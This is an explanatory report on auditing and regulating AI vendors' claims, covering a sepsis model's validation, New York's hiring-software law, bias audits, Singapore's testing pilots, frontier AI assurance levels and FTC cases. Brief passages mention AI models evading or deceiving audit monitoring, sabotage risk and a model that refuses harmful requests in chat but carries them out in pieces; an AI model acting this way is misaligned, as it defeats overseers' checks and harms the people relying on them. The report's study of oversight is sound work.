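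The institute also sends companies a survey, with 35 questions in 2026, about matters they rarely publish, such as protection for whistleblowers and the financial ties of outside testers. Three of seven companies had replied by the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and five of eight by that December (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, five of nine replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said the replies show that companies care (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so companies may be replying partly to improve their grade.

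Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and equip with the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to indicators about controls that only the developer of a closed model can maintain, but it does not explain why Mistral had no full safety framework for the panel to read. Axios also noted that the panel includes prominent researchers who are very worried about advanced AI. Their views probably affect the grades for "existential safety", where no company got more than a D+, more than they affect judgements about whether a company has published a policy.

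### A sepsis model at a Michigan hospital

Unlike these studies, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a product worked. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. The model regularly calculates a risk score for each patient, and a hospital can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold. The Blueprint later included the case among its examples of failure.

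In its documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and guessing would give 0.5. Wong and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.63 from the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

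They then calculated that with the alert threshold at 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model would have alerted staff to 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis. About seven of every eight alerts would have been false alarms, and the model would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of all those with sepsis.

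Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, which a hospital could reduce by raising the threshold. But it is a poor answer on the AUC, because that figure takes every possible threshold into account and could have been improved only by changing the model, for example by retraining it.

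In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported from company documents that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The company had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics.

The last change dealt with a basic flaw. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order as a clue can look accurate without telling the doctor anything new. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the Epic model did little better than chance when they counted only the predictions it made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected sepsis.

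Wong and colleagues studied one academic hospital system, and the model may have worked better elsewhere. They also had to choose a definition of sepsis, and theirs differed from Epic's. Epic's figures may well have been correct for the hospitals and definition it used. A vendor can therefore report its test honestly and still mislead a customer whose patients or records are different. This is why the Blueprint asks for tests in conditions close to real use.

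### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, goes further than a voluntary framework. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

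For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The findings do not establish that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. In practice, each employer judges for itself whether its use of a tool meets this definition. If a recruiter sees a candidate's score and also reads the résumé, the employer can decide that the score was not the most important factor and publish nothing.

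To an applicant, an employer that has decided its software isn't covered by the law looks the same as one that uses no software or one that ignores the law. The share of covered employers that published an audit could therefore be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers had covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 with published audits did. Wright and colleagues could not determine where in that range the true figure lies, which is why they call the problem "null compliance". The employer's decision about coverage is itself a self-assessment, and nobody outside can see it.

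Employers can also avoid the rule by keeping a person involved and arguing that the person makes the real decision. However, the experiments on risk scores give little reason to expect that person to catch the tool's mistakes.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths level that employers often treat as safe. The tools may have been fairly good, but an employer with a bad result could also reconsider whether the law covered its tool, or stop using the tool, and never publish the audit. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may explain the pattern. Disclosure theory also predicts this pattern when outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose.

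In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not legal findings, but a few borderline judgements would not explain so large a difference, so passing the department's review was weak evidence that a company had complied.

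The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations and had received only two about these tools. Three-quarters of the test calls that auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because a candidate who never receives a notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

### Reading documents compared with testing products

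Studies of public records can compare many companies on the same questions. They are good at showing that a policy has changed or that a promised report is missing. They do not require a company's cooperation, although a company can limit the findings by publishing less.

The sepsis study shows that this method would overlook a model's poor performance in use. Epic had documents describing its model's accuracy, so a researcher with a checklist could correctly have given it a point for reporting an evaluation. The model still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at a Michigan hospital. Wong and colleagues discovered this because they worked there and had both the model's scores and the patients' records.

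That kind of access is rare, and a study that depends on it covers one product at one site over one period. Its findings can also go out of date once the vendor changes the product, as Epic did. A survey of published documents is probably better for finding out whether vendors in general disclose their test results. For a hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts, a test on local data is much better.

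The search for notices in New York examined the use of products but relied on public documents, so it had the weaknesses of both methods. The students couldn't see the software or find out why an employer had posted no notice. Their results would have been much easier to interpret if every large employer had been required to state in a public register whether it used a hiring tool and why it thought the law did or did not apply. Some employers might lie, but they would be making a definite claim that an investigator could check.

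For tenant screening, a researcher could quickly check whether vendors publish error rates or name the person responsible for a score. Repeating the Michigan study would be harder because landlords have no record of how rejected applicants would have turned out as tenants, while the hospital learned which patients developed sepsis whether or not the model had flagged them. A large landlord could still compare scores with payments among its own tenants, and a vendor confident in its product could give researchers the data to do the same across many landlords.

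## Independent audits and certification

The Michigan sepsis researchers worked inside the organisation that used the product, but few auditors do. Auditors usually have to negotiate for access, often with the vendor whose claim they are checking.

### How to check a claim

An audit of a self-assessment has roughly seven steps:

1. The auditor and the vendor agree what the claim means, which version of the product it covers, and what evidence would show it to be false.
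2. The vendor gives the auditor access to records, staff and the product.
3. The auditor chooses which cases to examine, so that the vendor cannot offer only its best ones.
4. The auditor reruns the vendor's tests, designs new ones, or does both.
5. The auditor interviews staff to learn whether they follow the written procedure.
6. The auditor reports the findings and lists anything the audit left out.
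7. The auditor later checks whether the vendor fixed any problems and whether the product has changed.

Suppose a tenant-screening vendor claims that "users can reach a person who can reverse the decision". An auditor could reasonably require that a reviewer contact the applicant within two working days, and that a corrected score replace the old one everywhere the vendor stores it. The auditor would ask for a list of last year's appeals and check a random sample. If a sample of 60 showed no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

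The list of appeals may leave out people who gave up, so the auditor should compare it with phone and email records and file some test appeals through the public website. The auditor might also learn from interviews that reviewers need a manager's permission to change a score. A year without a reversal would not prove the claim false, but the vendor should be able to explain it. The auditor can do all this without the model's code but needs the cooperation of landlords, who make the final decision, and the vendor may be unable to promise that.

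A vendor can truthfully claim that "the system was tested for disparities" even if the test was poor or found a large disparity. The auditor should therefore ask for the groups, measure, threshold and result. Repeating the vendor's calculation on the same data would catch arithmetic mistakes. To find out whether the data represent the people the system will score, the auditor would have to examine how the vendor collected them, and preferably test the system on other data as well.

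### A hiring tool that passed its audit

Pymetrics is a hiring tool that has applicants play online games to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. It recommends applicants partly by comparing their play with that of the employer's current staff. Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* includes the report of a bias audit that the auditing company BABL AI completed in July 2025 under New York City's Local Law 144. BABL AI's client was Harver, whose platform now includes the games.

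The tool passed every part of the audit. The lowest impact ratio among racial groups large enough to include was 0.914, for Asian applicants, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

Harver ran the disparity tests itself. BABL AI checked them by inspecting documents and samples of the data, interviewing employees and watching some of the analysis. This is a legitimate kind of audit, but a pass means only that Harver's testing, governance and risk assessment met BABL AI's criteria. If a group's ratio had fallen below 0.8, the criteria would have required Harver to justify it, so a tool with a worse result could also have passed. BABL AI stated that it did not certify the tool as "bias-free". In its summary for customers, pymetrics nevertheless presented the audit as evidence "that our tools are fair and unbiased".

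The test conditions also limit what an employer can conclude. Race was unknown for 317,513 of about 475,000 applicants, or two-thirds, and the calculation left them out. Harver tested the default threshold for a recommendation, although the score bands are configurable. It also pooled applicants for different jobs, which can hide a disparity. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

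| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Finance job | 400 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 | 0.73 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,050 of 2,000 | 0.95 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths test, but the pooled figures pass easily.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in an analysis of pymetrics' earlier data, using about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The paper also analysed each position separately, which is how US guidelines treat discrimination. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants after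 correcting for the number of positions tested, since some would fail by chance. Without the correction, the figure was 17.6%.

The 2025 audit's pooled figures cannot rule out the same problem, though these results do not show that the audit was wrong. The models and applicants may have changed, and in Harver's 2024 data Black applicants had the highest recommendation rate of the groups large enough to count. An earlier outside study, which pymetrics funded, found that the seven models it inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. A model can meet that constraint in training and still have an adverse impact on the people who later apply.

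The terms of access probably mattered as much as the method. Bommasani and colleagues signed non-disclosure agreements covering proprietary information, but pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2026) that the lesson was "to always disaggregate". An employer could apply this in its next audit by requesting results for its own jobs at its own threshold.

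### Singapore's assurance pilots

Singapore has organised some of the most systematic trials of outside testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which in early 2025 paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and 12 of the 17 were for internal users. The foundation required that each application be live or intended for launch, and that the tester come from a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it.

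Participants found it difficult to decide what to test. They rarely used standard benchmark datasets, except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. They mostly built test data for the particular use because no suitable dataset was available. They relied mainly on human reviewers or another language model to judge the results, and many warned that the model's judgments need human checks. A vendor that reports only a benchmark score has therefore probably left out the tests that these participants found most useful.

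One pair, the tester Fairly AI and the Taiwanese start-up Mind Interview, worked on hiring. Mind Interview sells a tool that uses a language model to score candidates' answers to an employer's top three interview questions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), Fairly AI invented candidates who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers, then compared their scores using the four-fifths rule. Because the model's output varied from run to run, Fairly AI had to use statistics to decide how many times to repeat the test. The case study gives the threshold but does not state whether the tool met it.

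Giving every invented candidate the same answers lets auditors detect whether apparent race or sex changes the score, but not whether the tool favours a way of speaking that is more common in one group. Figures from Warden AI, a commercial auditor, suggest that this limitation matters. HRreview's *AI hiring tools outperform humans on fairness metrics, study shows* reported that 95% of hiring models in Warden AI's 2025 report gave consistent results when names and similar indicators changed, but only 85% produced equitable outcomes between groups. Pymetrics' games do not overtly contain demographic information, so a test that swapped names would have found nothing.

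The pilot's rules limited it to technical testing and excluded compliance with processes. Whether a rejected candidate can reach a person depends mostly on process, so the pilot could provide little evidence about it. BABL AI's audit of the games did not cover notices to candidates either. For the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which followed the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation does, however, list a lack of human oversight or recourse among the risks testers should consider. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, including two products for recruitment and job matching, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

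### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

An audit can involve a few weeks with a model or years inside a company. To distinguish such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. At higher levels, the auditor accepts less without verification.

| Level | Length and access | Could catch | Could still miss |
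|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | usually weeks; use of several model versions and a few internal documents | dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures in safeguards | undisclosed systems; staff who do not follow the documents |
| 2: moderate | months; some model internals, samples of logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
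| 3: high | several years; full access to all models, training data and decisions | most concealment and corner-cutting | deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | completely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommended that every developer of frontier AI start with at least Level 1, which was already feasible, and that the most advanced developers soon aim for Level 2. It counted among the first examples of Level 1 a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Level 2 was expected to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. The two highest levels would take until 2027 at the earliest,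 and only with substantial investment.

The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could find at Level 3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that hires an auditor by the Joint Commitment's deadline of 31 December 2026 could make its announcement much more informative by naming the level.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, not just its best-known product. An audit might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled while staff use a more capable version internally with fewer restrictions. A model might also refuse harmful requests in a chat but carry them out in pieces when a customer connects it to other software. In both cases, an accurate finding about the chatbot would mislead anyone who took it as a finding about the company.

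The proposal is less useful for judging a tenant score because it leaves out companies that only build on other companies' models, and suggests separate, sector-specific assessments for high-risk uses. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and stand to gain from more auditing, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. They are candid, though, about what each level would miss.

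### Certifying the company or the product

Some vendors will cite certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) defines such a system as the elements of an organisation that set its policies and objectives for AI, along with the processes for achieving them. An outside certifier assesses whether the organisation's system meets the standard. Certification is evidence about how the company runs its work, but a certified vendor could have a sensible process for reviewing bias and still sell a score that leads to voucher holders being rejected too often.

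A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to an older standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. It covers conflicts of interest, auditor competence, how long an audit should take, surveillance after the first certificate, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. ISO (2025) says the standard is needed because AI raises particular problems of ethics, data quality and transparency, which require auditors to have specialised knowledge. The standard should make careless certification less likely, but it does not extend the certificate to the product.

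ISO/IEC 42006 distinguishes between certifying a management system and certifying a product. Product certification falls under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although a management system certificate can form part of a product certification scheme and save the product's assessors from repeating some tests. A further standard applies if the vendor wants to put a mark of conformity on the product. A buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" beside a tenant score should therefore ask whether anyone has also assessed the score.

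The Cloud Security Alliance's Level 2 falls somewhere in between, because an outside assessor checks specific controls. At Level 1, a vendor can just answer that it reviews its audit policies every year. Under the Alliance's guidelines, an auditor checks the date of the last review, which executive signed the policy, and whether it covers automatic model updates. If an earlier audit found a problem, the auditor looks for a plan to correct it and evidence that the developer retested the model afterwards. The controls require an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes.

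An auditor following these guidelines may also review certificates, including ISO/IEC 42001, but should confirm that they cover the places where the developer trains and runs its models. Using existing certificates avoids repeating checks, but a Level 2 assessment may then rest partly on another auditor's work, so the buyer should find out which parts the assessor examined directly. Even in those parts, the auditor may confirm that a bias assessment took place without deciding whether the remaining disparity is acceptable.

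### Choosing and paying the auditor

Vendors still usually choose and pay their auditors. BABL AI reported that its fee did not depend on its decision, and that it followed the independence rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law passed after the Enron accounting scandal. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable decision, but auditors still want to keep their clients. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported far more accurately once plants stopped choosing and paying them.

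Brundage and colleagues accept this criticism and suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model, since there is little evidence on how well any would work for AI, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. In the meantime, they would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company being audited and require a waiting period for people who move between the auditor and the company. Accounting rules often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist auditor might find it hard to keep each client below that threshold.

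Auditors depend on companies for access as well as money. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) noted that companies give outside auditors access to their models voluntarily, and that pressure to release products quickly can cut into the time for testing. An auditor who publishes an embarrassing finding may be denied access to the next model. Auditors also lack adequate protection against lawsuits, particularly over access to information about how a system was developed, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for auditors who follow agreed rules, could help, but Brundage and colleagues warn against drafting one so broadly that nobody is liable for harm the auditor should have caught.

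### Missing standards and too few auditors

In 2022 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, based on a survey and interviews with people involved in algorithmic audits. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, and some way to evaluate or accredit the auditors.

More recent work suggests that the field still lacks much of this. *Can AI be Auditable?* draws partly on interviews with 35 auditors and describes shortages of tools, common metrics and training. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on audits of how AI fits into larger systems. More than 66% of the documents described a concept or proposal, over half did not specify the auditor's role, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations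 more than formal audits. It covered published research, so it could miss commercial audits that clients keep private.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited companies that sell AI for recruitment. Most had tested their tools for accuracy, and could truthfully have told customers so, but they had no standard measure or threshold. One aimed only for results "at least better than random". Another may have tested its tool on its training data, which could have hidden problems with accuracy and bias, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment*.

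Singapore is trying to fill both gaps. It has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents the standard as a way to make results reproducible and comparable. The government also announced a scheme in May 2026 to accredit testing firms, which GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) described as the first in Asia. The AI Verify Foundation has since accredited the first group.

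Accreditation should help buyers, because clients and other auditors have mostly judged an auditor's quality by reputation. But accreditation applies to the testing firm, not to the systems the firm tests. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cautions that an assessment covers a defined set of risks at one point in time and does not cover differences in deployment or later updates. The programme's accreditation lasts 12 months.

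Auditors are probably scarcest for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Requiring deep audits of every developer at once could cause many audits to be rushed. The paper suggests training academic researchers and letting firms combine specialists, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result.

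### Models that change after the audit

The proposal for frontier audits would tie each finding to conditions such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If a later change to the product materially alters one of these, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in the model's behaviour.

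There is not yet an agreed threshold for how large a change must be to count as material. A vendor of tenant scores could start by publishing the version and settings that the auditor tested, and withdrawing the claim when either changes. A landlord can also change how it uses the score. If the auditor tested the score as one factor among several and a landlord begins rejecting everyone below 600, the finding no longer describes the score's effect on applicants, even though the product is the same.

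### Vendors' objections on cost and confidentiality

Vendors object that audits are expensive, and thorough ones clearly are. Brundage and colleagues estimated, with great uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, while Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They acknowledge that a small start-up might abandon a product because it could not afford even a low-level audit. If audits are voluntary, careful companies also bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

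One reply to the objection about cost is that a single credible audit can spare every customer from investigating the product separately, and may help the vendor win contracts. Another is that the audit can be matched to the claim. Those prices are for companies developing frontier models, whereas checking whether applicants can reach a reviewer takes a sample of appeals and some phone calls. A vendor that rejects even this as too expensive has a weak case.

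The objection about confidentiality is stronger. An auditor with full access could leak a model or carry ideas to a competitor, and the law protects some information, such as applicants' records. Auditors in other fields handle similar problems by working on the company's premises, using its monitored computers, or dividing sensitive material among team members under strict non-disclosure agreements. Software can also help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing their secrets to each other, though so far only on small models not in commercial use.

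The results of an audit can also be public even when the auditor's access is confidential. The vendor can give its board the full report and publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. METR went further with one of Anthropic's safety documents, reading the complete text and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. A screening vendor could likewise let an auditor examine its full scoring model and comment publicly, so that applicants can learn the error rates while the weights stay secret from rival vendors.

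## False claims about AI and consumer protection law

A vendor that refuses audits is still accountable to a regulator for what it tells customers. A screening company doesn't have to say that it follows the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but if it does, American consumer protection law applies to that statement as it does to claims about other products. The regulator can act against a company that misleads people about following the Blueprint's principles, even though it has no power to enforce the principles themselves.

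### What makes a claim deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained what it considers deceptive in a 1983 letter to a congressional committee chairman, which BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* describes. An FTC notice in the Federal Register (2016) restates the test, which has three elements:

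1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in a practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It lists "failure to perform promised services" as an example of deception, which would seem to cover a company that promises human review and does not provide it. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. However, the FTC generally ignores puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that customers do not take seriously.

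Under a 1984 policy statement, a company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. A vendor that advertises an unbiased score without testing it has broken this rule, even if a later test supports the claim. How much evidence the vendor needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. If the advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as independent tests, the vendor must have it.

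The substantiation rule matters for self-assessments because it lets the FTC act without proving that a product is defective. Proving that a tenant score discriminates could require access to the model and years of applicants' records, but an investigator may be able to show that the vendor never tested for discrimination just by asking for the test results.

### Three sentences from a vendor's website

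"We value fairness" is probably puffery. It describes an attitude, a landlord would not expect any particular test result from it, and it is hard to think of a record that could prove it false. However, the FTC considers the overall impression of an advertisement, so the same words under a heading like "Tested for bias" could be part of a factual claim.

"We follow the AI Bill of Rights" is harder to classify. A landlord could reasonably take it to mean that the vendor has compared its product with the document and does most of what it asks. A vendor that has never made the comparison has no basis for the claim. The résumé-ranking vendor that answered yes to 18 of its own 20 criteria has a stronger defense. Its lawyer could argue that nobody understands "follow" to mean meeting every expectation in a 73-page document, especially since many apply only "where appropriate". A regulator could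 reply that the vendor never told customers about the two criteria it failed. Either side might win, so an agency with limited staff would probably look for an easier case.

The claim "Every denial is reviewed by a person" is the easiest of the three to enforce. An investigator could compare the list of denials with the list of reviews, and if there were 10,000 denials and only 9,200 reviews, the claim would be false. The vendor might still argue about what "reviewed" means. If staff approved each denial in four seconds, a reasonable applicant would probably feel misled, but this would be less certain proof of a false claim than a missing record. The vendor also needs evidence before it makes the claim, which is difficult when landlords issue the denials. The vendor would be safer promising only what its own staff do, for example that they check every score below 500 before sending it.

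### The FTC's cases against IntelliVision and Workado

In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, had advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market without evidence for either claim. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system. IntelliVision had said that it trained the software on millions of faces. According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, it had used images of about 100,000 people, and NIST's test results undermined the company's claims.

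The FTC's order, finalised in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It does not limit how biased the software itself may be.

Researchers disagree about how to measure bias, but this mattered little for a claim of "zero" bias, because a substantial gap in error rates between groups would contradict it. The FTC could also allege that evidence for the claim was missing without deciding which measure of fairness was correct.

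Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It claimed more than 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs like ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC's summary in the Federal Register (2025). In its April 2025 complaint, the FTC cited independent tests that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the model only to classify academic writing. Even if the 98% figure had been correct for academic writing, it would have misled a customer who wanted to check a blog post. Epic's accuracy figures for its sepsis model similarly did not hold for patients at a Michigan hospital.

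The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from advertising its tool's accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence." The company also had to retract its earlier claims and notify customers, CyberScoop reported. But the people most affected by a wrong result may not be customers. A freelance writer who lost work because a client trusted the detector might not hear about the settlement.

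Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC announced no payment in either case. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. A company that has never been under an order therefore risks fairly little with its first false claim, apart from legal fees and damage to its reputation. Under the deterrence condition, so small a penalty would deter false claims only if the chance of getting caught were high.

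### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts and summarises clinical notes. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, at least four Texas hospitals had used the software. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Troutman Pepper (2024) reported that it also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

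Texas called these figures "likely inaccurate" but, unlike the FTC in its later case against Workado, did not give a measured rate of its own. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its rate was accurate, and stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement. It also told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The public evidence against Pieces is therefore weaker than that against the other two companies.

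The settlement requires Pieces to either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A hospital needs that explanation because "1 per 100,000" means little unless the company says what it counted. If Pieces counted individual statements and a typical note contained 50 of them, the rate would be about one severe error in every 2,000 notes, compared with one in every 100,000 if it counted whole notes.

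The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can rescind it after one year if Pieces asks.

### Whether later FTC policy changed these cases

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review its earlier orders and seek to modify or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the agency set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The Rytr case was about what customers could do with a product, unlike the cases against IntelliVision and Workado, which alleged that the companies had made false claims about their own products.

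As of January 2026, the FTC does not appear to have reopened either of those two orders. The FTC's *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp* and its page on Workado both still described final orders at that time. The agency's current leadership brought the Workado case and approved the order a month after the Action Plan came out. Both administrations therefore seem to accept false accuracy claims as a target. The Texas settlement rests on state law, so the FTC cannot undo it.

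On 1 July 2026, however, the FTC proposed a new use of the deception rule. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a system's output away from what they reasonably expect, even if it is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI law. The FTC (2026) described its concern as the pursuit of "undisclosed ideological objectives". Most of the agency's earlier AI work concerned claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

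The proposal is not a rule, and the FTC does not seem to have adopted a final version. It would leave the older cases intact. But if a tenant-screening company adjusted its model to reduce a racial disparity, as the Blueprint recommends, and did not disclose the adjustment, the FTC might accuse it of distorting the score. Disclosing the adjustment would probably be safer because, under the proposal, truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception.

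The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared it to the agency's failed attempt in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. The FTC does quote AI companies' marketing as evidence that they promise the best answer they can give, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). But a general promise of good answers is a much weaker basis for a case than a specific figure such as "98 percent".

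### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities the day before. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

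On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators can use these documents to compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew at the time. Outside researchers could not make that comparison when they scored the companies' published documents.

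OpenAI replied that safety was a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It had also warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

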